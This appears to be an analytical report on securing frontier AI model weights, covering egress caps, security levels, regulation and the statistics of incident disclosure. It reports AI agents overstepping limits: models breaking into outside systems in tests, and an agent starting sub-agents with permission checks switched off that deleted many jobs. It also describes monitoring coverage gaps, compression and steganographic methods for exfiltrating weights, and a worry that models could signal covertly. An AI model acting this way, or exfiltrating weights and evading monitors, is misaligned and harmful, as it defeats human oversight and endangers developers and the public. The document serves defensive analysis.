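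The claim that labs say more about guarding their weights is mainly true of Anthropic, and to a lesser extent of OpenAI. xAI is also a lab, but its one sentence about motivated non-state actors tells an outsider very little. Google has explained its general protections in more depth than any lab. Its papers on server start-up and code approval describe each mechanism step by step, including the exceptions, while Anthropic gives each control a sentence or two. However, the papers don't establish how well Google guards Gemini's weights.

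### How long a theft takes under an egress limit

Egress limits take advantage of the large size of model weights more than any other control does. Copying out 2 terabytes of weights takes 200 days under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, as in the earlier example, and 20 days under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day.

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Companies already compress models by up to four times to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately. A thief can compress the weights further and repair the damage later. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how much compression this allows.

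The method splits the weights of each layer into small groups and builds a codebook, a short list of typical groups. The thief replaces each group with the number of the closest codebook entry, then compresses the remaining errors the same way, up to four times over. After the theft, he rebuilds approximate weights from the codebooks and trains the model a little more to recover lost performance.

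Brown and colleagues tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion weights, normally stored at 16 bits each. They retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the text used for its original training. The original model scored 56.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Compressed copies scored 54.9 at 1.15 bits per weight and 48.4 at 0.58. A model with random weights given the same retraining scored 25.6, about what guessing would get, so the retraining alone did not supply the knowledge. A copy compressed to 1.15 bits per weight by a leading conventional method scored 23.5.

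The paper calls the 1.15-bit result sixteenfold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The table applies this and other ratios to the 2-terabyte example, assuming the weights start at 16 bits each and the thief uses the whole allowance.

| Compression | Data to move | Cap of 10 GB a day | Cap of 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 GB | 200 days | 20 days |
| 4 times, already used to run models cheaply | 500 GB | 50 days | 5 days |
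| 14 times, the 1.15-bit result | 144 GB | 14 days | 1.4 days |
| 32 times, assumed in the paper's GPT-4 scenario | 62.5 GB | 6 days | 15 hours |
| 100 times, the paper's upper claim | 20 GB | 2 days | 5 hours |

If the developer already stores its weights at 8 bits each, they are partly compressed, so the lower three ratios should be halved.

I would not put much weight on the bottom rows.

The bigger Qwen2-7B fared much worse, falling from 70.5 to 65.5 at about 3 bits per weight and to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits. Brown and colleagues retrained it on a twentieth as much text, so the result doesn't show whether bigger models are harder or easier to compress. Their most striking figure, 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. They lacked the resources to test what the rebuilt model could do. A multiple-choice test may also miss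 damage that would matter in long, difficult tasks.

Compressing weights about fourfold is routine, though, and that alone cuts 200 days to 50. A developer that sets its cap by the full size of the weights therefore overestimates how much the cap protects them.

The cap also has to leave room for customers. The paper assumes a service that sends ten pages of text to each of 100 million users a day, or about 3 terabytes in total. That is more than the size of the weights in the example, so a cap on the whole service would be useless. The developer has to cap each cluster of servers separately. A cap of 10 gigabytes a day would let a cluster serve about 330,000 such users. However, a thief who controlled several clusters could take a piece of the weights from each.

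Brown and colleagues also modelled a thief who hides the weights in the model's answers to 200,000 fake accounts. If a tenth of that text can carry hidden data, he extracts 0.6 gigabytes a day. They assume GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion weights, which would take up 3.6 terabytes. Extracting a model of that size would take 6,000 days, or 188 if the weights were compressed 32 times.

Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day. The chance of finishing unnoticed is then 0.999 raised to the power of the number of days the theft takes, which gives about 0.25 per cent for the full weights and 83 per cent for the compressed ones. If the daily chance of detection is 1 per cent instead, the chance for the compressed weights falls to about 15 per cent. The quality of the monitoring therefore matters as much as the cap, and the paper has no data on it. They call their detection figure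 "highly situational" and acknowledge that they ignore the extra risk a thief runs by sending more data.

### Defences against compression

One defence they tested was training the model so that its weights are harder to compress. This raised the cost of compression by 3 to 10 per cent, which would lengthen a 14-day theft by about a day.

Another defence is to repeatedly transform the weights in ways that leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. A thief can partly undo this with standard linear algebra. Brown and colleagues recovered a single layer with few resources but found rebuilding a whole model much harder, so the defence may still slow a thief down.

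They favour a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. Adding one took a tenth of a second on a single chip, and they could still read it without error after some further training. They did not test it against a thief trying to remove it, and it does not prevent theft. If a developer ever gets to examine the thief's copy, the watermark could help prove that the model was stolen and identify which site leaked it.

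Ordinary network defences may be more effective. Unusual traffic should stand out on a server that only answers customers. The paper also suggests keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that produce images, sound and video, with a limited connection between them. In the GPT-4 scenario, adding one image per user per day cuts the time needed for a theft with compression from 188 days to less than four, because images give the thief much more traffic to hide in.

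### Whether the controls work as described

A published control may have exceptions or may not cover everyone. In May 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining work. It also said outside auditors had reviewed the initial design and made important suggestions, but it did not say what they were. The commentator thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an external review of the August report but did not.

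The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for a large group of contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The same setting also turned off the logging that might have revealed the gap, according to ai.rud.is. These filters guard against misuse, not weight theft, but any control on the list could fail in the same way.

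There is similar reason to doubt the monitoring. Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, and a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says the first of these incidents went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic replies that the incidents took place in an outside company's test environment and that its internal security was not a factor. That is a fair point about the weights, but it doesn't show how quickly Anthropic would notice a problem in its own systems.

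AI agents make insider threats harder to guard against, because an agent with an engineer's permissions is in much the same position as an insider. Anthropic uses Claude heavily for coding, research and security. In February 2026 it said that employees usually had to approve unfamiliar commands, but that their review was weak because almost nothing they saw was malicious. A second AI model checked at least a tenth of most employees' code edits and commands, and flagged about 10,000 items a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In one test the checking model caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated attacks, but Anthropic had not tested the filter that followed, which might discard a real alarm.

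By August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitoring covered 25 per cent of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which models used tools. A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Separately, an employee not covered by the monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs, which staff discovered because the jobs were missing. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this, but its monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who uses the sensitive clusters.

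The case also suggests that a young company can have the kind of forgotten systems that trouble Microsoft. Anthropic, founded in 2021, already had outdated instructions on a sensitive cluster, and its 2026 effort included retiring legacy infrastructure.

Growth also makes the labs harder to secure. Outside contractors need access to some systems, and in April 2026 a few of them accessed models they were not supposed to, though not the weights. Anthropic began its effort that month because it had concluded that its exposure was "growing faster than our defenses". According to ai.rud.is's summary of the August report, new computing capacity also comes from providers whose security varies in maturity.

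## The case that no developer can yet stop a capable state

Some people think it hardly matters whether the labs or the cloud providers are ahead on security, because the better-run developers can keep out criminals but none could keep out an intelligence service that made a serious effort. They think China could steal a model from Google or Anthropic if it wanted one badly enough, and that the differences between Google's chips and Anthropic's approval rules would mostly affect how long the theft took.

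This argument holds only if every developer falls short of what would stop a capable state and the differences between developers are small compared with that shortfall. There is decent evidence that they all fall short, but much less that the differences are small, and some evidence suggests they aren't.

### Estimates of where developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level at which a system should stop crime syndicates and insiders. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. In an account carried by Daily Sabah, Reuters said it could not independently verify the report. The Free Press Journal (2026) gives the grade as "at or below" level 3, which could mean much lower, but Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of the same story, also puts the companies only slightly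 short of that level.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, told the Financial Times on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She considered that well below what a company needs to defend itself against a state like China.

None of these accounts identifies who carried out the assessments, when, or which systems they covered. The two unnamed people may have seen the same assessment, and Rosen may know of it too, so the three may not be reporting independent findings. The coverage also gives no level for Google, Microsoft, Meta or xAI, and nothing in it compares the labs with the cloud providers, so it is not evidence that the labs are behind.

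Neither company disputed the grade in the replies these outlets reported. According to Newsit, OpenAI said that model security was a core priority and that it had many layers of protection, some using AI. Anthropic accepted that it needed to invest more against advanced state threats, and called protecting the most powerful models a matter of national security that requires companies and governments to work together.

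According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 Risk Report that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently protect against sophisticated insiders or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. This is good evidence about Anthropic, which knows its own systems and has little to gain from making them sound weak. It is weaker evidence about other developers, because Anthropic can't inspect Google's defences, for example, and a company whose security falls short has a reason to say that its competitors' does too.

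Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. It thinks models are improving faster than defences are maturing, so capable attackers will gain a larger advantage over defenders. It also thinks stealing a model's weights becomes more attractive as other routes to the model are closed. For example, a foreign company that used to train an imitation on Claude's answers may now run into identity checks and reworded outputs.

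The broadest estimate comes from Lisa Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that brings together security staff from labs, government and data centres. In *Security*, a talk from 30 May that year, she estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might be starting on SL4, while some were much lower. She was giving her own impression and did not assign a level to any company. If her estimate and the Financial Times' grade are both right, OpenAI and Anthropic probably haven't moved up much in eighteen months, though neither the estimate nor the grade was based on an agreed test.

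Her estimate counts against the idea that developers have similar security. A developer at SL1 is as far below SL3 as SL3 is below SL5, measured roughly by the budgets RAND gives its attackers. Each gap is a factor of 1,000. Even a developer at SL2 can withstand only a hundredth of the budget that one at SL3 can.

People who think the ranking hardly matters can argue that a state would get through at any of these levels, even without a billion-dollar operation. A developer at SL3 is already exposed to the standard operations that the most capable countries can run more than 100 times a year. But some RAND experts trusted the SL3 measures against every attacker, and if they are right, most of this gap in protection disappears.

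### What stopping a state would take

SL4 already requires hardware protections and isolated storage for the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a much more detailed plan for SL5. Its acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's security chief, several Anthropic security staff and a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency (NSA), though they may not all endorse the whole document. The standard is a first draft and concentrates on measures that take years to arrange.

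The plan is mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. Such a lab would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it would lose less by cutting the model off from the internet.

Suppose a researcher at this lab wants to change how the model trains. She leaves her phone outside and enters through a small chamber with interlocking doors, which lets in one person at a time. The room meets the construction standards American intelligence agencies use for handling secrets. It normally has no windows, and its network has no outside connection. She can try out ideas on this network, but the machines that hold the weights run only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed. Those machines form a "weight enclave", a separate network inside a single building.

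Hardware enforces the enclave's limit on outgoing data, so the limit should hold even if the thief has beaten every other defence and nobody has noticed. The lab can keep legitimate traffic under the limit by removing the model's working notes from its answers before the answers leave the enclave.

Spies can also recover information from the radio signals that electronic equipment gives off. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want the enclave's server racks to reduce those signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. They worry that an advanced model might vary the signals to communicate with someone outside.

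The limit on outgoing data makes it difficult to train a model across several sites. If a training update is about as large as the weights, sending it over the network would take as long as stealing them. The plan bans network links between enclaves, so any larger transfer has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might exchange updates by disk once a day, but they call this speculative and say that training across sites may not be feasible.

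Every site on the network has to meet the full requirements, so Anthropic, which has dozens of computing contracts, would probably have to keep its most sensitive models out of most of the sites it rents.

Current chips don't meet the plan's requirements either. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the features that isolate memory and verify code depend partly on the main processor, and the makers of commercial AI chips do not claim to protect them against physical attack. The plan calls for chips that resist tampering and can shut out the rest of the server without relying on the main processor. Designers have to include these features before a chip is manufactured, so a lab can't order them at the last minute. The lab would also test a sample of the chips it receives and inspect critical hardware, for instance with X-rays, because a backdoor added at the factory could bypass every other protection.

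Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers could enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. They would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form, give interviews, and go through new checks every 13 months. But a private company can't search government intelligence files, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough to catch a spy planted by a major state.

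They also acknowledge a weakness that more spending can't yet fix. A lab needs outside data, such as text and code, and an attacker can hide instructions or poisoned examples in it. The plan calls for screening all incoming data in a separate area, but no known screening method reliably catches a sophisticated attack.

The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, warns on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that labs are likely to automate AI research before SL5 exists. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. To be ready by then, a lab would have to start on the buildings and chips now, before it has the model that would justify the expense.

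### Why companies may not pay for it

Rosen said the companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can see. These measures can all slow research. An engineer who can't experiment on the systems that hold the model weights has to wait for testing and approval, and someone who can't read about a colleague's work may repeat it.

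Thiergart thinks the strict compartments of secret government programmes would make AI labs far too unproductive. She argues that government clearances take too long for the industry and that the labs rely heavily on technical staff who are not US citizens. She also doubts that leading engineers would move to the desert to live beside a data centre. The 2026 plan is meant to reduce some of these problems. It allows offices in places like San Francisco to join the secure network through encrypted links, and lets AI models run research experiments in confined areas outside the enclave without full human review.

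Neither Rosen nor Thiergart estimates the size of the slowdown. If it were 20 per cent, a lab that was the only one to adopt the measures would fall about ten weeks further behind an otherwise equally fast rival every year. Customers would notice the weaker model but could not easily see that the lab's security was better.

A lab has its own reasons to prevent theft, since it has spent heavily on the model, but much of the damage would fall on other people. Two days before the Financial Times story, the NSA said unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though US officials added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model that could make such discoveries, banks and government departments might suffer far more than the lab. A company that considers only its own losses will spend less on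 security than the public would want, even if it judges those losses correctly.

### What government could do

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examined how such a requirement might work by looking at seven American schemes that enforce security standards in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Federal agencies and industry groups set up these schemes because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate protection.

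The schemes had more gaps when the body in charge lacked expertise or resources, set poor requirements, or did not properly check compliance and punish violations. Mitch and colleagues sketched four approaches for AI.

| Approach | Who has to comply | How outsiders check | Expected security | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | Inspections, audits and break-in tests by government | High, including against states | Heavy |
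| Approval for federal use | Developers that choose to sell to the federal government | Outside audits and regular scans for flaws | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that choose to join | Outside audits and regular scans for flaws | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | No compulsory checks | Low | None |

These ratings are the researchers' judgement of proposed designs, not measurements of working ones, but the reasoning behind them is sensible. A voluntary scheme can't require too much, because companies would leave or never join. A law that covers every developer of high-risk models avoids this problem, and no American lab loses ground to another by obeying it.

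It would not slow a Chinese lab, though. Mitch and colleagues say strict rules risk damaging American competitiveness and creating barriers to smaller companies. They think strict rules may still be justified if frontier AI could eventually cause a catastrophe, but that lighter ones may be enough if the danger is more modest.

A legal duty also can't give private companies resources they have no way to get. The strongest approved network encryption devices are available only to the US government and its contractors, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, and a government programme for trusted chip manufacturing has similar limits. Rosen wants the companies to have access to classified threat assessments and specialist government expertise. In her talk, Thiergart suggested rewarding labs that reach a given security level, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations.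 These rewards would help labs with the cost of starting early, which a fine for later failures might not do.

### Why the differences between developers still matter

Most people who might steal a model don't work for a major intelligence agency. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's existing safeguards may be effective against cybercriminals. This protection matters because a criminal gang with the weights could use the model for fraud without any restrictions, or sell a copy to a state that lacked the skill to steal one. So even someone who worries only about states should prefer a developer at SL3 to one at SL1.

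Making theft more expensive also helps, even if theft remains possible. Stealing a model like Gemini Ultra with a standard $10 million state operation would cost far less than training it, while a top-priority $1 billion operation would cost five times the model's reported training cost. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because newer models may cost more to train and a state without enough advanced chips might pay almost anything. But a state can run only a few top-priority operations, and one it uses against an AI lab can't be used elsewhere.

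Partial defences also make an attacker try again. If a $10 million operation has a one-in-ten chance of success, a state would on average need ten attempts and spend $100 million. Each attempt gives the defender another chance to discover the attacker. By the time one succeeds, the developer may have replaced the model with a better one. Thiergart thought that strong security could gain time and make attacks by other countries much more expensive, though she did not claim in her talk that labs could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely.

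Customers have more ordinary worries. A hospital that sends patient records to an AI company needs to know whether criminals or careless staff could get at them, and it can't learn much about that from the company's inability to stop China.

For a regulator, the weakest leading developer may matter more than the strongest. Suppose two labs have equally good models, but one reaches SL4 while the other stays at SL2. A state that wants such a model will probably steal it from the lab at SL2, and the other lab's spending will have protected its own model without keeping the capability from that state. An inspector with limited staff would therefore want to find the lab at SL2 first. The grades in the Financial Times cover only two of the leading developers.

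## What a record of known incidents can and cannot show

Anyone comparing the other developers has to rely largely on incidents that have become public. An incident becomes public only if someone notices it and someone who knows about it discloses it. The company with the fewest known incidents may have good defences, or it may have poor monitoring or have kept incidents private.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That finding is now a year old and doesn't cover anything that came to light in 2026. It also doesn't rule out a theft that a company suspected but couldn't prove, or proved but didn't disclose.

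Even if model weights have been stolen, the public probably wouldn't know. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed. Liu, Sarabi and colleagues observed in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015) that organisations mostly report a breach when an outsider has noticed it or when the law requires it because customers' private information has leaked. Model weights are not customer information, so that legal requirement may not apply. Developers that signed the European Union's code of practice for AI have promised to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but those reports don't necessarily become public.

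A rough calculation shows that a few thefts of model weights could have happened without any becoming public. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each ran a 5 per cent risk of weight theft every year for five years, and that one theft in ten became public. On average there would have been two or three thefts. The chance of a public theft at any one developer in any one year would be 0.5 per cent, so the chance of hearing about none in 50 developer-years would be 0.995⁵⁰, or 78 per cent. If the yearly risk were 30 per cent and half of all thefts became public, that chance would fall to about 3 in 10,000. The absence of known thefts is therefore good evidence that theft has not been both common and easy to notice, but poor evidence against a few quiet thefts by intelligence services.

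### What five quiet years are worth

The same arithmetic applies to a single company's clean record. In another illustrative example, a secure firm has a 5 per cent chance of a serious compromise each year, and an insecure firm has a 30 per cent chance. Neither has had a publicly known breach in five years. How much should that record raise our confidence that a firm is secure?

How much a record of known incidents can show depends on the share of compromises that become public, which depends on both detection and disclosure. If a firm detects half of its compromises and discloses 40 per cent of those, only 20 per cent become public.

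With that share, the secure firm's chance of a known breach in one year is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 per cent. Its chance of five clean years is 0.99⁵, or 95.1 per cent. For the insecure firm, the yearly figure is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 per cent, and the chance of five clean years is 0.94⁵, or 73.4 per cent. The clean record therefore favours the secure firm by only 95.1 to 73.4, or about 1.3 to 1.

| Share of compromises that become public | Secure firm: chance of five clean years | Insecure firm: chance of five clean years | How far a clean record favours the secure firm |
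|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 1.03 to 1 |
| 20% | 95.1% | 73.4% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 90% | 79.4% | 20.7% | 3.8 to 1 |

Someone who began by thinking the two kinds of firm equally likely would end up 56 per cent confident in the firm's security if a fifth of compromises become public, and 79 per cent confident if nine in ten do. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 from a clean record alone would take about nine years at the higher share and about 44 years at the lower one, which is longer than any AI lab has existed.

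Nobody knows what share of incidents is reported. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2015) cites surveys in which security professionals estimated that 60 to 89 per cent of incidents go unreported, but warns that the surveys were informal and that nobody can confirm the figures. The reported share is probably even lower for state operations, if RAND's interviewees are right that the vast majority of the top-level attacks they knew of never became public.

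The table also assumes that the same share of each firm's compromises becomes public. That seems unlikely, since a firm with weak defences may well have weak monitoring. If 90 per cent of the secure firm's compromises become public but only 10 per cent of the insecure firm's do, the secure firm has a 79.4 per cent chance of five clean years and the insecure firm has an 85.9 per cent chance. A clean record would then be slight evidence that a firm is the insecure one.

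### When the firm with more known incidents looks safer

In a second illustration, an open firm has had two known incidents in five years and reveals 90 per cent of its incidents. A quiet firm has had no known incidents in the same period and reveals 10 per cent. We want to estimate how many incidents each firm really has in a year.

We need a starting assumption about firms in general. A convenient one is a Gamma(1,1) distribution, under which we expect one incident a year before seeing any evidence, with low rates more likely than high ones. If incidents arrive independently at a steady rate, we update the distribution by adding the count of known incidents to its first number, and the years of observation multiplied by the share of incidents revealed to its second. We multiply by the share because five years at a firm that reveals a tenth of its incidents provide as much information as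 half a year of full disclosure. The new estimate of incidents per year is the first number divided by the second.

For the open firm:

- known incidents: 1 + 2 = 3
- effective years: 1 + (5 × 0.9) = 5.5
- expected incidents a year: 3 ÷ 5.5 = 0.55

For the quiet firm:

- known incidents: 1 + 0 = 1
- effective years: 1 + (5 × 0.1) = 1.5
- expected incidents a year: 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67

So the firm with two known incidents has the lower expected rate, but the gap is small and both estimates are very uncertain. On these assumptions, there is about a 49 per cent chance that the quiet firm's true rate is higher. The quiet firm's expected rate is higher because we know so little about it that a very high rate remains possible.

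The result depends heavily on the disclosure rates, which nobody outside the firms knows. If the quiet firm reveals half of its incidents, its estimate drops to 1 ÷ 3.5, or 0.29, and it looks much safer than the other firm. The two estimates are equal when the quiet firm reveals about one incident in six.

We could instead treat the quiet firm as equally likely to reveal 10 per cent or 90 per cent of its incidents, since we don't know which is right. Its silence is then evidence about its openness as well as its security. A firm that reveals 10 per cent has a 67 per cent chance of showing no incidents in five years (1 ÷ 1.5), while one that reveals 90 per cent has an 18 per cent chance (1 ÷ 5.5). Since this firm has shown none, the probability that it reveals only 10 per cent rises from 50 to 79 per cent. Averaging the expected incident rates in the two cases, weighted by their updated probabilities,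 gives 0.56 incidents a year, almost the same as for the open firm.

This does not make disclosed incidents a good sign in themselves. If two firms each disclose 90 per cent of their incidents, the one that has had two still looks worse than the one that has had none, whose estimate would be 0.18.

### Whether outside signals predict breaches

Because the public record is so thin, an outsider might do better to look for signs of carelessness that are visible from the internet. To test this, Liu and colleagues collected 258 measurements of organisations' networks without the organisations' cooperation. Some recorded poor management, such as misconfigured name servers or website security certificates that a browser would reject. Most tracked how many of an organisation's IP addresses appeared each day on public blacklists for sending spam, hosting fake login pages or scanning other networks.

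They then took more than 1,000 reported incidents from mid-2013 to the end of 2014, trained a statistical model on the earlier ones and tested it on the later ones. The model flagged 90 per cent of the organisations that went on to report an incident and 10 per cent of those that did not. It would have caught four of five of the largest breaches of 2014, narrowly missing the one at Target.

That is a strong signal, about nine to one, and better than the clean record in either illustration. But when breaches are rare, most alarms are false. *Beyond the click*, a study of tracking software on hospital websites, found a reported breach in 3 per cent of its yearly observations of hospitals. If Liu and colleagues' model were equally accurate for 1,000 such hospitals, it would flag 27 of the 30 with a breach and 97 of the 970 without one. Only 22 per cent of the flagged hospitals would have had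 a breach. The model would be more useful for reassurance, since only 3 of the 876 unflagged hospitals would have had one.

A bigger problem for AI developers is that this research largely leaves out spies and insiders, the people they most need to keep away from their weights. Liu and colleagues excluded physical theft and deliberate misuse by insiders, and said their method was not designed to predict highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives. The largest of their three databases included 368 attacks on web applications and only 16 cases of espionage.

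Their method also doesn't reliably distinguish a cloud provider from its customers. When someone defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, Liu and colleagues had to count the incident against the hosting company, Linode, because it owned the web address. A scan of Amazon's network could also pick up its customers' carelessness. An AI lab that runs its models on rented machines would instead benefit, since its most important systems may sit at addresses registered to someone else.

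Security-rating companies sell scores based on similar measurements. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (Hanad, Acheli and colleagues, 2026) quotes claims that two of these companies make about their own products. BitSight rates organisations from 250 to 900, and says that those at 400 or below are five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as those at 700 or above. SecurityScorecard says an F grade means 13.8 times the risk of an A. Both claims compare opposite ends of the scale, so they don't help us choose between two developers that both get good grades.

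Independent results are more mixed. *Risky Business* (Edwards, 2019) analysed 3.2 billion BitSight measurements of nearly 37,000 organisations. It found that those with poorly configured encryption, exposed services or file sharing tended to have more infections by botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The infection of an office computer is a bad sign, but it is very different from the theft of a model.

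Choi and Johnson (2021), in *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*, matched ratings with reported breaches and found that low ratings were associated with a higher risk. According to HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, the probability of a breach at a low-rated hospital was between 14 and 33 per cent. Even at 33 per cent, about two out of three low-rated hospitals would have no reported breach.

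The raters also disagree. Caramancion, Keskin and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management*, compared different raters' scores for the same organisation and found that they were similar but did not fully agree. Hanad and colleagues describe the disagreement as substantial. They also found, in data from a commercial rating platform, that fewer of the platform's checks tended to apply to low-scoring organisations, so a score may partly reflect how much a rater can see. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) adds that ratings miss many aspects of a company's internal security. These would include two-party authorisation and egress limits, which are not visible from the internet.

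### Whether past breaches predict later ones

Yearly breach counts vary so much by chance that a bad year may not mean security has worsened. Edwards and colleagues analysed 2,234 American breaches that became public between 2005 and early 2015, and concluded that neither the size nor the frequency of breaches had grown over the decade. News reports at the time described a worsening crisis, and one industry report counted 62 per cent more breaches in 2013 than in 2012. To test whether chance could explain such a jump, the researchers fitted a model with a constant underlying rate and simulated ten-year histories from it. Breaches rose by 62 per cent or more in 15.3 per cent of the simulated year-to-year changes.

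Those were national totals. A single company's count is far smaller, so it varies even more from year to year in relative terms. A company whose true rate is one known incident a year will have none in 37 per cent of years and two or more in 26 per cent. Someone who praised it after a year with none and condemned it after a year with two would mostly be responding to luck.

The breaches were also more bunched than they would be if they arrived independently at one constant rate. Edwards and colleagues suggest that breach rates vary between organisations and between attackers, which the Gamma(1,1) assumption allows for. If organisations' rates differ, an organisation's past breaches should be of some help in predicting its future ones. But the study did not follow individual organisations over time, so it can't show how much.

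NetSec.News' *Study Analyses Hospital Data Breach Risk* reports that 216 American hospitals disclosed 257 breaches of more than 500 patient records between late 2009 and 2016, and that 33 of the hospitals had more than one. If there were about 5,000 hospitals in all and the breaches had been spread among them at random, only about six would have had two or more. So repeat breaches at hospitals seem much more common than chance would produce.

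That doesn't prove that the 33 hospitals were careless. Larger hospitals and teaching hospitals had a higher risk, and a hospital that is large one year will still be large the next. A first breach may also make staff look harder and find a second they would otherwise have missed.

### Correcting for size and exposure

Organisations with more to steal and more ways in will tend to have more incidents, even if they are just as careful as others. *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* compares hospitals that had breaches with hospitals that never did. The breached hospitals averaged 349 beds against 225 and held nearly three times the assets. They also spent almost four times as much in total on IT staff, and roughly $24,500 a bed against $9,800. Looking at the spending figures alone could give the misleading impression that hiring IT staff causes breaches.

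*STRisk* (2024), a paper on predicting hacking, mentions a similar result, in which organisations that spent more on IT security had a higher risk of a breach. The most likely explanations are that organisations with more to lose spend more, and that better-funded security teams find more intrusions.

The obvious way to correct incident counts for company size is to divide by the number of employees. Suppose a cloud provider with 100,000 staff has had six thefts of employee accounts in five years, and a lab with 2,000 staff has had one. The provider's rate is 0.012 thefts per 1,000 employees a year, and the lab's is 0.1, about eight times as high. The lab's rate is very uncertain because it is based on one incident, but the provider no longer looks six times worse.

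Which figure matters depends on the question. The rate per employee is some indication of how careful each company is. But if any of those accounts could lead to the weights, the provider's total of six is the more worrying number. If only 200 people at each company can get near the weights, neither total is very informative, and it is more useful to count the incidents involving those 200.

Dividing by size can also overcorrect, because larger organisations do not necessarily have larger breaches. Edwards and colleagues found no significant correlation between enrolment at American universities and the number of records lost in a breach.

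Incident counts should also be adjusted for years of exposure. Google has had something worth stealing for more than two decades, while Anthropic began in 2021, so a raw count covers many more years for Google. Attackers' interest is harder to measure, but a clean record is stronger evidence of good security at a company that state hackers try to break into every week than at one they have ignored. Some incidents are also easier for outsiders to notice. An intrusion at a large cloud provider may affect thousands of customers, any of whom might notice and complain, while a theft of model weights from a lab might leave no sign outside the lab.

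### Questions to ask about an incident

Since incident counts are such weak evidence, it is better to look closely at each known incident. Two useful measures are time undetected, which runs from the start of an intrusion until anyone discovers it, and disclosure delay, which runs from when the company discovers the intrusion until it tells those affected or the public.

| Question | A reassuring answer | A worrying answer |
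|---|---|---|
| What did the attacker reach? | A test system with no route to the weights | The store of weights, or the accounts that control it |
| How capable did the attacker have to be? | Able to find a flaw nobody else knew of | Able to type in a leaked password |
| Who found it? | The company's own monitoring | A customer, a journalist or another government |
| How long was the time undetected? | Hours | Months |
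| How long was the disclosure delay? | Days | Months, or until a newspaper called |
| Had the cause occurred before? | No | Yes, and the company had said it was fixed |
| Did others check the repair? | Outside testers tried the same route and failed | Nobody but the company has vouched for it |

Capability here means what the attack required, regardless of who carried it out. Companies have an obvious reason to call their attackers sophisticated, and even an elite state group will use a stolen password if that works. If a developer claims SL3, losing data to a top-priority state operation is consistent with that rating, but losing it to a hobbyist means the rating was wrong.

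How long an intrusion goes undetected matters especially for the theft of model weights. If an egress limit stretches a theft to 50 days, an intrusion caught in a week would fail, but one that lasts three months could succeed. Published figures for time undetected tend to be too low, because the company may lack logs from the early part of the intrusion, and intrusions that nobody finds aren't counted.

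Some disclosure delay is reasonable, since announcing a vulnerability before fixing it invites more attackers. The delay is mainly useful for judging how far to trust the company's silence at other times. If a company promptly reports an incident it could easily have hidden, we have reason to assume that it discloses a larger share of its incidents, which makes a clean record more informative. We have reason to assume a lower disclosure rate when a company's incidents usually come out through other people.

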